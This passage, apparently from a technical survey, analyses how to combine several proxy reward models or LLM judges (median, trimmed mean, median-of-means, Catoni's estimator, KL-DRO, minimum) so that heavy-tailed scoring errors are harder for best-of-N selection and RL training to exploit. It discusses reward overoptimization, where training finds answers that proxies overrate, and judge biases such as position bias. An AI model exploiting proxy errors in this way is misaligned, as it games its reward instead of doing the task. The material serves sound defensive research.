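Standardizing failed, as expected, since it sets no fixed limit. Clipping probably failed because its limits moved up with the model's scores. In a separate test, lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward reduced the damage. During a second pass through the training data, the win rate declined with minimum–maximum rescaling but stayed fairly stable with the sigmoid.

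The benefit varied with the model and algorithm. With PPO, training on the original score also collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the sigmoid prevented this. Training did not collapse for Qwen3-4B, and under GRPO the original score did slightly better than the sigmoid, with a win rate of about 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best model reached during training. They attribute much of its effect to the critic, the part of PPO that predicts future rewards and becomes unstable when rewards are large. They did not measure error tails, so the results support bounding rewards but do not show that heavy tails caused the collapse.

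Limiting low scores can help too. *LongR* (2026) uses a reward that cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit. Clipping it at −1 raised the overall score on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, from 36.23 to 36.98. The gain is small, but all five subsets improved.

A cap does not correct a proxy that rewards the wrong thing at ordinary scores. Viswanathan and colleagues trained reward models on a mix of preferences about following instructions and preferences for hedging words such as "possibly". They then clipped the most extreme 20% of rewards during training. Clipping worked well when 10% of the preferences favored hedging, but they call the result "disastrous" when 20% did. They suggest that clipping removed part of the useful reward instead of the reward for hedging.

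Their own method groups answers that the reward model cannot reliably distinguish, and numbers the groups in order. Across 24 comparisons on mathematics and instruction following, it clearly beat the original rewards in 10 and was never clearly worse. Like ranking, it discards the size of extreme scores, but it also ignores small differences that are probably noise.

Any cap also hides real differences above it. With a cap of 8, answers that deserve 8 and 10 receive the same score, so best-of-N can't prefer the better one. In GRPO, if every answer to a question reaches the cap, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. *GRRM* (2026) describes this effect in machine translation, where judges often gave the maximum score even without an added cap. The problem grows as the model improves and more of its answers reach the cap. A developer can set the cap at the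 point where higher proxy scores no longer come with better trusted labels.

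## Using the median or the trimmed mean

If one of five proxies is badly wrong, their average is too. The median stays close to the truth unless at least three proxies have large errors in the same direction, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores stays close unless at least two do. If the errors are independent, two or three large errors in the same direction are much rarer than one large error.

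### How ordering the scores thins the tail

All the proxies score the same candidate, so each score is the same true value plus that proxy's error. The median score is therefore the true value plus the median error, and the trimmed mean of the scores is the true value plus the trimmed mean of the errors. This means we only need to study the errors.

Let p be the chance that one error exceeds x. The k-th largest of n independent errors exceeds x only if at least k of them do. If p is small, almost all of that chance comes from exactly k errors exceeding x, which gives

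P(k-th largest error > x) ≈ C(n, k)·p^k,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k proxies out of n. With a power-law tail, p is c·x^(−α), so p^k is c^k·x^(−kα). The k-th largest error therefore has an upper tail index of kα.

The same argument applies to the lower tail. The k-th largest error is also the (n + 1 − k)-th smallest, so if underratings also have index α, its lower tail index is (n + 1 − k)α. The upper and lower indices add up to (n + 1)α, so reporting a different rank makes one tail lighter only by making the other heavier. In a panel of n = 2m + 1 proxies, the median has index (m + 1)α in both tails, while the minimum has index nα in the upper tail and only α in the lower tail.

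A trimmed mean that drops g scores from each end averages the remaining n − 2g. The largest score left is the (g + 1)-th largest of the panel. If it is far above the others, it raises the average by its excess divided by n − 2g, so

P(trimmed mean too high by more than x) ≈ C(n, g + 1)·P(one error > (n − 2g)·x)^(g+1).

The tail index is (g + 1)α. With g = 0, this is the formula for the plain average.

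Dombry, Tillier and Wintenberger (2021), in *Hidden regular variation for point processes and the single/multiple large point heuristic*, prove the corresponding result for a sum that leaves out its k largest terms. Their example is an insurance contract in which a second company pays the k largest claims. When the remaining cost is extreme, the cause is typically k + 1 very large claims. Similarly, a large error in a trimmed mean usually comes from large errors in g + 1 proxies.

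Real proxies may have different tail indices. The k proxies most likely to have large errors together are then the k with the heaviest tails, so the index of the k-th largest error is the sum of the k smallest indices. One proxy with a very heavy tail therefore sets the index of the mean but only lowers the index of the median. For example, if five proxies have indices of 0.8, 1.5, 1.5, 3 and 3, the mean has index 0.8, the trimmed mean with g = 1 has 2.3, and the median has 3.8.

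### The running example

Each of the five proxies has a 1% chance of overrating a candidate by more than 10 points. The median overrates the candidate by that much only if at least three proxies do, and there are 10 ways to choose three from five. If the proxies' errors are independent, the chance is about 10 × 0.01³, or 1 in 100,000.

The trimmed mean with g = 1 averages the middle three scores, so the second-largest error must be above 30 points to raise it by more than 10. One proxy errs by more than 30 points 0.19% of the time, and the chance that two do is about 10 × 0.0019², or 1 in 27,000. (Combinations of three smaller errors bring it closer to 1 in 25,000.)

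| Overrating of more than | Mean | Trimmed mean, g = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 in 224 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 points | 1 in 632 | 1 in 216,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 100 points | 1 in 7,071 | 1 in 27 million | 1 in 3.2 billion |

An error twice as large is 2.8 times as rare with the mean, 8 times as rare with the trimmed mean and about 23 times as rare with the median.

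The median is better than the trimmed mean only against sufficiently large errors. For five proxies, the formulas give 10·P(one error > x)³ for the median and 10·P(one error > 3x)² for the trimmed mean. With a power law, the median's probability is lower only when the chance that a single proxy's error exceeds x is below 3^(−2α). For α = 1.5, this threshold is 3.7%, so the median is better at every level in the table. For α = 3, the threshold is 1 in 729, so the trimmed mean is better against all but quite rare errors.

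### How many proxies restore a finite variance

The variance is finite when the tail index is above 2. The next table shows g, the number of scores a trimmed mean must drop from each end to raise its tail index above 2. This requires at least 2g + 1 proxies, and with exactly that many, the trimmed mean is the median.

| Tail index of one proxy | Scores to drop at each end | Smallest panel |
|---|---|---|
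| 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |

Cauchy errors have an index of 1, so the median of three has an index of 2, which gives it a mean but no finite variance. The median of five has an index of 3. Wu and Tong (2026), in *orderStatMoments*, calculate its variance as 1.22, on a scale where half of all single errors lie between −1 and 1. None of the other four ranks in a panel of five has a finite variance.

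Software can return a finite variance where none exists. When Wu and Tong used the Python library SciPy to compute the variance of the minimum of five Cauchy draws, it returned about 10^16 without a warning, although that minimum has no mean and so no finite variance. Simulations have the same weakness, because the variance of any finite set of results is finite.

Adding a fourth proxy does not improve the tail index. The median of four scores is the average of the middle two, which makes it a trimmed mean with g = 1. Two large errors are still enough to move it, so its index is 2α, the same as for the median of three. The constant changes because the larger of the two middle errors has only half the weight. In the running example, the median of three is more than 10 points too high about 1 time in 3,300, and the median of four about 1 time in 13,000. This gain disappears when α is 0.5.

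For the median of an even number of scores, some software, including PyTorch, returns the lower of the two middle scores instead of their average. With four proxies, that score has an upper index of 3α and a lower index of 2α, which suits a developer who fears overrating. Anyone judging an existing system should check which median the code uses.

### When more proxies fail than the rule allows

A trimmed mean breaks down when g + 1 scores are arbitrarily bad, so its breakdown point is (g + 1)/n. The median of an odd panel has a breakdown point of (n + 1)/(2n), just over one half. The tail index of the combined score is α times the number of bad scores needed to break it down.

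Below the breakdown point, bad scores can still move the result. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026), in *No-Harm-Jury*, use the median of five language models' scores to judge whether medical answers are harmful. They state that if at most two of the five are unreliable, the result equals the median of the other three. That is true only if one bad score is too high and the other too low. Suppose the reliable scores are 6, 7 and 8 and both bad scores are 60. The median of all five is 8, the highest reliable score, while the median of the three reliable scores is 7.

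The median of five proxy scores stays within the range of the reliable scores as long as at least three are reliable, which limits how far failures can shift it. If three scores have independent normal errors and the other two fail high, the expected median rises by 0.85 standard deviations. For proxies with an ordinary standard deviation of 3 points, that is about 2.5 points, enough to decide between close candidates.

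Both rules can do badly beyond their breakdown points. With scores of 6, 7, 7, 60 and 80, a trimmed mean with g = 1 drops the 6 and the 80 and averages 7, 7 and 60 to get 24.7. The remaining bad score has a weight of one third, compared with one fifth in the plain mean. The median of these scores is still 7. If a third proxy fails and the scores become 6, 7, 60, 70 and 80, the median is 60, a bad score that is not averaged with any reliable one.

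Two failures of different sizes can also be enough to distort the version of trimming that drops the two scores furthest from the mean. With scores of 6, 7, 7, 60 and 80, this rule removes both high scores. But if the last score is 200, the mean of the five is 56, so the rule drops the 200 and the 6 and keeps the 60, which is closest to the mean. The upper tail index is therefore again 2α.

### Choosing how many scores to drop

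The tail index α sets a minimum for g, because the variance is finite only if g + 1 is above 2/α. The choice of g also depends on how often the proxies fail. On the HelpSteer 3 benchmark, the judges that Acharya and colleagues tested returned unreadable output 3.4% of the time on average. Suppose five judges fail independently at that rate and the pipeline records each failure as the lowest score.

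| Rule | Failures that can move it without limit | Share of answers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 or more | 16% |
| Trimmed mean, g = 1 | 2 or more | 1.1% |
| Median | 3 or more | 0.04% |

Acharya and colleagues found that judges' failures are correlated, so real failures coincide more often than this. They also object to the trimmed mean because, unlike the median, it requires the developer to set the expected failure rate in advance. For judges that return several scores per answer, they prefer the geometric median, which equals the ordinary median when each judge returns only one score.

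A fixed trimming percentage is a poor guide for small panels. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, recount that Stigler compared estimators on real datasets in 1977 and found that dropping 10% from each end was often among the best choices. But 10% of five scores rounds down to zero, and a panel needs ten proxies before this rule drops any.

A developer who expects only overratings can drop more scores from the top than from the bottom. Dropping the two highest of five scores and averaging the other three gives an upper index of 3α, like the median. In the running example, this average is too high by more than 10 points for fewer than one in 10 million candidates. But a single underrating can lower the result without limit, and with normal errors the result is about 0.55 standard deviations too low on average. This bias does not affect the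 ranking if all candidates have the same spread of errors.

### The price when errors are normal

Dropping scores wastes information if none of them is bad. Wu and Tong approximate the standard deviation of the median of n scores, for large n, as 1/(2f·√n), where f is the density of the errors at their median. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, f is 1/(σ·√(2π)). The variance of the median is then π/2 times σ²/n, or about 1.57 times the variance of the mean.

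With normal errors, the median loses less precision relative to the mean when the panel is small. Its variance is 1.35 times the mean's for three proxies and 1.43 times for five. The trimmed mean of five with g = 1 has only 1.14 times the variance of the mean. The median of five is therefore about as precise as an average of 3.5 proxies, and the trimmed mean is about as precise as an average of 4.4.

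As the tails get heavier, the median becomes less variable than the average well before the variance of a single draw becomes infinite. For a Pareto distribution with index 3, Wu and Tong calculate a variance of 0.051 for the median of five draws and 0.15 for their average.

*Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (Liu and Roberts, 2026) compared the rules inside an optimizer. The algorithm minimizes a function that it can only evaluate with noise, so it evaluates each point several times and combines the results. With normal noise, the mean, median, trimmed mean and median-of-means performed similarly. The results changed little with noise from Student's t-distribution with index 3, but with index 1 the three robust rules did better than the mean.

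They also simulated evaluations that fail outright. The median did much better than the others when the algorithm repeated every evaluation a fixed number of times, but it could lose this advantage when the algorithm adjusted the number of repeats as it went. The disadvantage of using the median therefore seems small in practice, although repeated evaluations of one function are closer to independent than the scores from a panel of judges.

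### What the finite-sample theory guarantees

The calculations above assume a particular tail. Statisticians have also proved bounds on the trimmed mean's error that hold for every distribution with a finite variance. As the permitted failure probability δ shrinks, these bounds grow only as √log(1/δ). The bound that Chebyshev's inequality gives for the plain average grows much faster, as √(1/δ).

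Lugosi and Mendelson prove this for a variant that is easy to analyze. It uses half of the data to set a lower and an upper cut-off. In the other half, it moves any value outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, then averages that half. With n values in each half, the error is at most 9σ·√(log(8/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 56 values in total.

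The theorem by Oliveira and colleagues covers the ordinary trimmed mean. For a chosen x, the rule drops x²/2 values from each end, rounded up, and the chance of an error above

(12.2 + 9.7·x)·σ/√n

is at most 4·e^(−x²/2). The theorem also limits x according to the number of draws, and with fewer than 28 draws the stated probability is above 1, so the guarantee is empty. Its constants are large too. It improves on Chebyshev's bound for the average only for errors rarer than about 1 in 3,000, which takes about 120 draws.

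In this theorem, the number of values to drop depends on the confidence level the user wants. Lugosi and Mendelson show that this dependence is unavoidable if one assumes only a finite variance. Under a stronger assumption about the tails, Oliveira and colleagues prove that one fixed choice works for a range of confidence levels, but their explicit condition requires at least about 1.3 million draws.

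Their result for infinite variance is more relevant to heavy tails. It also lets an adversary replace a share ε of the values. The error is then at most a constant times the sum of two terms:

- The first is ν_p·ε^((p−1)/p), where ν_p is the p-th root of the mean of |error − mean|^p. It comes from the replaced values, and more draws do not reduce it.
- The second is ν_q·(log(4/δ)/n)^((q−1)/q), for q between 1 and 2. It comes from ordinary sampling and shrinks as n grows.

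No estimator can improve on either term by more than a constant factor for all such distributions. To achieve this bound, the trimmed mean must drop εn values from each end plus another log(4/δ), rounded up. With five proxies, one of them bad, and 95% confidence, it would have to drop 1 + 5 = 6 scores from each end, which is impossible with only five scores. The theory therefore explains why trimming works and how fast it improves with more data, but it gives no usable guarantee for a panel of five. For a panel that small, the order-statistic formulas are more informative if the developer has measured the tails.

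### Skewed errors

One objection to the median is that it estimates the wrong quantity when errors are lopsided. Suppose each proxy is 1 point too low nine times in ten and 9 points too high once in ten. The errors average zero, so the mean of many proxies approaches the true value. The median of five proxies is 1 point too low unless at least three of them are too high, which happens 0.9% of the time. On average, the median is 0.91 points too low and the trimmed mean with g = 1 is 0.70 points too low.

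If every candidate has this error distribution, the shift is the same for all of them and does not affect their ranking. The median is then better for choosing between candidates, because its standard deviation is 0.92 points, compared with 1.34 for the mean.

The shift does not cancel when candidates have different error distributions. Suppose candidate A is worth 7 and has these skewed errors, while candidate B is worth 6.5 and every proxy scores it correctly. The median of five proxies gives A a score of 6 and picks B 99% of the time. The mean of a very large panel would reliably pick A. The mean of five proxies is right on average, but it still picks B 59% of the time, because that is how often none of the five errs upward.

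According to Liu and Roberts, a rule is safe to optimize if the quantity it estimates ranks all candidates in the same order as the true objective. They recommend the median when it meets this condition, especially if evaluations can fail. If the mean defines the objective, they advise against switching to the median because that may change the problem. The mean would define the objective if, for example, each proxy represented a group of users and the developer wanted the highest average satisfaction.

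The objection applies in reverse to proxies that occasionally overrate answers. In the running example, errors above 10 points raise the mean error by 0.3 points and hardly affect the median. If such errors are more common for long answers than for short ones, the mean favors long answers, while the median mostly does not. The choice between the mean and the median depends on whether the proxies are right on average or right most of the time. A developer can check this by comparing the mean and median error for each kind of answer in a labeled sample.

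### When the lone dissenter is right

The median also discards minority scores that are correct. In *No-Harm-Jury*, five language models score each medical answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, such as false information or loss of privacy. The system takes the median for each kind and flags the answer as critical if any median reaches 0.4.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa print all the scores for two answers. For one, the psychological harm scores were 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, so the median is 0 even though two of the five models gave scores above 0. The social harm scores for the other answer were 0, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which also have a median of 0. All of these scores are below the threshold, so no rule for combining them would have flagged either answer for these harms.

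On the second answer, the dissenting model may have been right. The answer diagnosed typhoid fever, and four models scored it between 0.5 and 0.7 for false information, while the fifth gave it 0.3. The median was 0.6, so the answer was classed as critical, and the mean of 0.54 would have led to the same verdict. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa note that the case is a textbook presentation of typhoid, so the verdict may be a false positive. However, the dissenting model had also written the answer and may have scored it leniently for that reason. Without labels from physicians, the example cannot show how often dissenting models are right.

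The privacy scores are stronger evidence for the objection. One model, Nemotron-30B, gave privacy scores 2.33 times as high as the panel's average. Yet the median for privacy was above zero for at most 1.6% of the answers in any of the three datasets, and it led to only one critical verdict among 2,849 answers. The median worked as intended if Nemotron-30B was oversensitive, but if the model was detecting real problems that the others missed, the median removed nearly all of them.

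Suppose 1% of answers have a privacy fault that only one proxy can detect. That proxy flags 90% of the faulty answers and 2% of the others, so a lone flag is correct 31% of the time. The median catches none of these faults, while a rule that accepts every lone flag catches 90% of them. If a person can check the flagged answers, which make up only 2.9% of the total, accepting lone flags is clearly better because that person can easily discard the false alarms.

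The median suits proxies that are all meant to measure the same thing. A proxy added to handle cases that the others score badly should have its own score and threshold, because the others will determine the median in those cases.

### A higher index only delays the failure

The next table returns to best-of-N in the running example and shows the error, in points, that one candidate in N exceeds.

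| Candidates | Mean | Trimmed mean, g = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 585 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 million | 2,714 | 33 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 271,000 | 333 | 77 |

The improvement is very large for practical numbers of candidates. At a million candidates, the median's figure is 17 points, not far above the 9.1 points for an average of five proxies with normal errors. But the median's tail is still a power law, so this figure keeps growing as a power of N, and the winner's advantage over a random draw still shrinks toward zero. The advantage eventually shrinks as N^(−2/9) for the median, much more slowly than the N^(−2/3) for the mean.

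Training against a KL penalty has the same limit in principle. Gaining 100 points from errors above 100,000 points requires a KL divergence of about 0.035 with the median, compared with 0.0034 with the mean, and relying on rarer, larger errors can still bring the divergence arbitrarily close to zero. However, the starting model would produce an answer with a median error above 100,000 points only about once in 10^23 attempts, compared with once in 224 million for the mean. Training is therefore very unlikely to find one by chance, as long as the proxies' errors are independent.

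## Using median-of-means and related estimators

Extreme errors have little effect on the median, but it estimates the middle of a distribution, which can differ from the mean. Median-of-means estimates the mean while limiting the effect of a few extreme scores. It splits n scores at random into k groups of m and takes the median of the k group averages. One group gives the plain mean, and n groups give the plain median.

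### Why it works

Suppose the scores are independent draws with variance σ², split into k groups of m. By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average lies more than 2σ/√m from the true mean with probability at most 1/4. The median of the averages can lie that far away only if at least half of the averages do. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a count of independent events exceeds its expected value by a given amount, this happens with probability at most e^(−k/8).

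For a failure probability of δ, this requires k = 8·log(1/δ) groups, rounded up. Lugosi and Mendelson state the resulting guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

σ·√(32·log(1/δ)/n).

Statisticians call such a guarantee sub-Gaussian because it depends on n and δ in the same way as the bound for normal errors and differs only in the constant.

That constant is large, so the guarantee improves on Chebyshev's bound for the plain average only when δ is below about 1 in 160, which takes at least 41 groups. The guarantee is most useful when many estimates must be accurate at once. To be 95% sure that the estimates for 1,000 candidates are all within the error bound, a developer can set δ to 0.05/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, for each candidate. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the error of the plain average by 141·σ/√n, while the bound for median-of-means with 80 groups is about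 18·σ/√n.

### The guarantee when the variance is infinite

The same argument works if the mean of |error − mean|^(1+ε) is a finite number v, for some ε between 0 and 1. Lugosi and Mendelson use 8·log(2/δ) groups and give the bound

8·(12·v^(1/ε)·log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015), in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators*, place the constants differently:

(12v)^(1/(1+ε)) · (8·log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)).

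Their version follows from the bound by Bubeck and colleagues, under which a group's average differs from the true mean by more than η with probability at most 3v/(m^ε·η^(1+ε)). Setting this bound to 1/4, solving for η and using 8·log(1/δ) groups gives the formula. For ε = 0.5, its overall constant is about 10, compared with 18 in the survey's version.

The error of median-of-means shrinks with n no faster than the plain average's. Its advantage is in limiting rare large errors. With ε = 0.5, reducing δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies the plain average's error bound by 22, but the median-of-means bound by only 1.26.

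### Why no estimator can do much better

Consider two judges that are exactly right in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, the first is 50 points too high and the second is 50 points too low, so their mean errors are +0.5 and −0.5. If a developer collects 60 ratings from either judge, there is a 55% chance that all 60 are exactly right. The two judges are then indistinguishable, so any rule for combining the ratings must return the same number for both, and that number is at least half a point away from one judge's mean rating.

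Devroye and colleagues use a pair of distributions like this to prove a general limit. For more than five draws and any δ between 2e^(−n/4) and 1/2, every estimator has some distribution with variance σ² on which its error exceeds σ·√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. The guarantee for median-of-means is therefore within a factor of √32, or 5.7, of the best possible. With infinite variance, the corresponding limit is

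(v^(1/ε)·log(2/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)),

which again matches the guarantee up to a constant. Rules that rely on symmetry can escape these limits when the errors really are symmetric.

### A poor choice for a small panel

Five proxies can be split into at most five groups, with one score in each, and median-of-means is then the median. The theorem guarantees only that the result is off by more than 2σ with probability at most e^(−5/8), or 54%. An exact count of the ways three or more groups can fail lowers this bound to 10%, but Chebyshev's inequality gives a bound of 5% for the plain average of the five scores.

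With nine proxies, median-of-means can average the scores in three groups of three and take the median of the averages. Each average still has tail index α, and two of the three must have large errors to shift the median far, so the combined index is 2α. The plain median of all nine scores has an index of 5α because five scores must have large errors. The table applies this to nine proxies with the errors from the running example.

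| Rule for nine proxies | Tail index | Chance of overrating by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 1 in 300 |
| Median-of-means, three groups of three | 3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Trimmed mean, g = 1 | 3 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| Median | 7.5 | 1 in 79 million |

The trimmed mean has the same tail index as median-of-means but makes large errors far less often, because a bad score that isn't trimmed has a weight of one seventh instead of one third. It also requires no arbitrary grouping. Median-of-means is of little use here, and different proxies don't share a common mean for it to estimate.

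### Sampling one judge many times

Repeated ratings of one answer by one judge fit the theory much better, since they are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose a developer asks a judge 60 times how many minutes of expert work an answer would save. In 44 runs the judge estimates 8 minutes. In 15 runs it detects a mistake in the answer and estimates 4 minutes. In one run it returns 300 because it gives its estimate in seconds instead of minutes.

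The developer wants the mean because it counts the mistake in proportion to how often the judge notices it. The 59 sound estimates average 6.98 minutes.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean | 11.9 |
| Median | 8 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 7.25 |
| Trimmed mean, one estimate from each end | 7.03 |
| Median-of-means, 15 groups of four | 7 |

The mistake does not affect the median. Median-of-means returns 7 for about 98% of random groupings and 8 for the rest. The lightly trimmed mean does equally well, but only because just one estimate is faulty. If three estimates were in seconds, dropping one estimate from each end would give 17.2, while median-of-means could not exceed 8. Trimming 10% would still remove all three, but it would also discard some of the runs that detected the mistake.

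Median-of-means does better here because the extreme estimate distorts only one group's mean. The worst-case guarantee does not explain the advantage, since it is the same for both estimators. With 15 groups of four, the argument above shows that median-of-means falls within σ of the mean with probability at least 98.3%, and Chebyshev's inequality gives the same figure for the plain average. When the noise is normal, median-of-means with k groups loses as much precision, relative to the plain average, as a median of k scores does.

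### Repetition does not remove a judge's bias

Real LLM judges vary enough between runs for repetition to matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of runs disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict, and on 28% of questions, more than 20% of runs did. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. It took 11 runs, on average, for a majority vote to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time.

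Averages over many items are steadier. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the typical gap between neighboring models in the benchmark's ranking is about as large.

But more runs only bring the result closer to the judge's average verdict, which may be wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Yagubyan found that the answer in first position won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent across runs and still have a severe position bias.

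Suppose each judge has a lasting bias that varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1 point, and different judges' biases are independent. Each rating also adds independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table gives the standard deviation of the averaged rating's error.

| Ratings | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| One judge, 60 times | 1.01 |
| Five judges, once each | 0.63 |
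| Five judges, 12 times each | 0.47 |

Five ratings from different judges are better than 60 from one. A developer who can collect 60 ratings can divide them among several judges, estimate each judge's mean from its repeated ratings, and then combine those means with a rule suited to a panel, such as the median. Using several judges helps less if their biases are correlated.

### Catoni's estimator

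The plain mean is the number y for which the differences between the scores and y add up to zero. Catoni's estimator replaces each difference with a function ψ that grows much more slowly. It solves

ψ(a·(x₁ − y)) + … + ψ(a·(xₙ − y)) = 0,

where ψ(t) = log(1 + t + t²/2) for positive t, and ψ(−t) = −ψ(t). The setting a depends on the variance, the number of scores and the desired confidence. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that, with the right setting, the error stays below

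σ·√(2·log(1/δ)/(n − 2·log(1/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The constant 2 under the root is the best possible. For 60 ratings at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.37σ, compared with 0.58σ from Chebyshev's inequality for the plain average and about 1.3σ for median-of-means. At that confidence level, it needs at least eight scores.

The main drawback of Catoni's estimator is that the developer must know the variance, or at least an upper bound on it. An extreme score also keeps some influence. In the example with minutes, if the developer uses the standard deviation of the sound estimates (1.7 minutes), the estimate of 300 enters the equation as 7.4 instead of 55.5. The result is 7.7 minutes, which is much better than the plain mean but worse than median-of-means. The estimator therefore suits noise with a known, finite variance better than it suits outright faults.

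### The mean of medians

If the noise has no mean, group averages do not converge and median-of-means loses its guarantee. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) instead takes the median of each group and then averages the medians. It assumes that the noise is symmetric and exceeds y in size with probability at most y^(−α), where α can be any positive number. The median of m scores then lies within 4^(1/α) of the center with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−m/8), so the second step averages numbers that are almost certainly bounded.

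With groups of about √n scores, the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) regardless of the tail index, and smaller groups bring the rate close to n^(−1/2). Median-of-means has a rate of about n^(−1/3) at a tail index of 1.5 and no guarantee at 1 or below. However, the proof requires very large samples, about 6,600 scores with groups of √n.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from noisy rewards. The test used 20 options, 10,000 rounds and noise drawn from Student's t-distribution. At a tail index of 3, existing algorithms also performed well. At indices of 1.02, 1 and 0.5, adding the mean of medians clearly outperformed the earlier methods, including those based on median-of-means.

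Symmetry is essential because, without it, noise that has no mean also has no obvious center to estimate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a mean of zero can replace symmetry when the index is above 1, but this does not hold for lopsided noise. In the example with minutes, medians of groups of eight average about 7.8 and approach 8 as the groups grow, although the sound estimates average 6.98. With nine proxies in three groups, the plain median is again far better than the mean of medians, which has the same tail index as median-of-means, 2α, and overrates about one candidate in 30,000 by more than 10 points.

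### Protecting against overestimates

The guarantees so far limit overestimates and underestimates equally. Van Parys and Zwart argue that this is the wrong criterion for optimization. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate is disappointed when that estimate is too high, whereas an underestimate only risks missing a good option. They therefore cap the chance of overestimating the mean at e^(−λ) and look for the rule that gives the highest estimates within that limit.

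For scores that cannot be negative, they recommend an estimator called KL-DRO (distributionally robust optimization with the KL divergence). It considers every distribution Q for which KL(data ‖ Q) is at most r = λ/n, and returns the lowest mean among them. This equals the largest value, over all a ≥ 0, of

e^(−r)·G(a) − a,

where G(a) is the geometric mean of the scores after adding a to each. With r = 0 the result is the plain mean.

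For the 60 estimates in minutes, r = 0.05 gives 6.9, with a nominal 5% chance of overestimating. The bound that Van Parys and Zwart prove for finite samples is weaker, so guaranteeing 5% requires r to be about 0.125, which gives 6.3.

A simpler way to be cautious is to subtract √(2r)·s from the mean, where s is the standard deviation. On the same data with r = 0.05, this gives 11.9 − 11.9, or about zero. The single estimate of 300 raises the penalty as much as it raises the mean, so one overrating makes a decent answer look worthless. Subtracting a fixed margin is not cautious enough, because under a power law the chance of an overestimate then falls only as a power of n. Van Parys and Zwart also object that median-of-means, Catoni's estimator and truncated means, unlike KL-DRO, need advance information about the variance or another moment.

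They prove that, for power-law scores and large n, no rule with the same protection for every distribution can reliably give higher estimates than a slightly less cautious KL-DRO. KL-DRO's chance of being too low by a fixed amount also falls as fast as the plain mean's. These results suit repeated ratings from one judge better than a panel of five. KL-DRO protects only against overestimating the judge's mean rating, so it can still overrate an answer that the judge overrates on average.

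### Recommendations from noisy optimization

From their work on optimizers that repeat noisy evaluations, Liu and Roberts conclude that no estimator is best in every case. Besides the median, which they favor when it ranks options correctly, they recommend:

- **median-of-means** when the mean defines the objective and the noise has finite variance
- a **trimmed mean** in the same situation, if its bias can be kept small
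- the **plain mean** when the noise has light tails, where it remains competitive.

They argue for robust rules partly because an optimizer may need many accurate estimates at once. A quadratic model in ten variables uses 66 estimates, so for the whole model to be reliable 90% of the time, each estimate must be reliable 99.84% of the time. They point out that the factor for this confidence level is 627 in the bound for the mean and 6.4 in the bound for robust rules. Once the constants are included, however, the difference is much smaller, and median-of-means needs about a third as many evaluations as the mean.

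Their experiments also show when median-of-means performs poorly. Each evaluation had a 20% chance of failing and returning −10,000, and the optimizer combined 30 evaluations per point. On the larger test problems, the median solved about 95% of cases, while the mean, the trimmed mean and median-of-means each solved only 10% to 15%. Median-of-means used five groups of six, and a group of six contains at least one failure 74% of the time, so most group averages were useless. The trimmed mean dropped only 10% of the values from each end, which is half the failure rate, so some failures usually remained in the average.

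This suggests a limit on group size. If each rating fails independently with probability p, a group of m ratings has no failures with probability (1 − p)^m, which must be well above one half. At a failure rate of 20%, this probability is only 51% even for groups of three. At 3.4%, the average rate for unreadable output on HelpSteer 3, groups should contain well under 20 ratings.

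## Using the minimum, and why heavy lower tails defeat it

The minimum is too high only if every proxy overrates the candidate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) give the usual argument for using the minimum, that optimization has nothing to exploit as long as at least one proxy does not overrate the candidate.

In the running example, where errors are independent, the minimum overrates a candidate by more than 10 points only if all five proxies do, which has probability 0.01^5, or 1 in 10 billion. The probability is 1 in 100,000 for the median and 1 in 224 for the mean. With n proxies, the minimum's upper tail index is nα, which is 7.5 here. A developer who drew a billion candidates would have about a 10% chance of finding one that the minimum overrates by more than 10 points.

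### One low score is enough

Suppose the lower tail in the running example matches the upper one, so each proxy also underrates a candidate by more than 10 points 1% of the time. The minimum is then more than 10 points too low whenever any of the five proxies is. This happens for 4.9% of candidates (1 − 0.99^5), compared with 1% for a single proxy and about 0.45% for the mean.

For large errors, the minimum of n proxies is n times as likely as a single proxy to be too low by a given amount, and n^α times as likely as the mean. Its lower tail index is still α, so its variance is infinite when α is 1.5. Adding proxies makes overrating rarer but underrating more common. With ten proxies, the minimum overrates one candidate in 10^20 by more than 10 points, but underrates 9.6% of candidates by that much.

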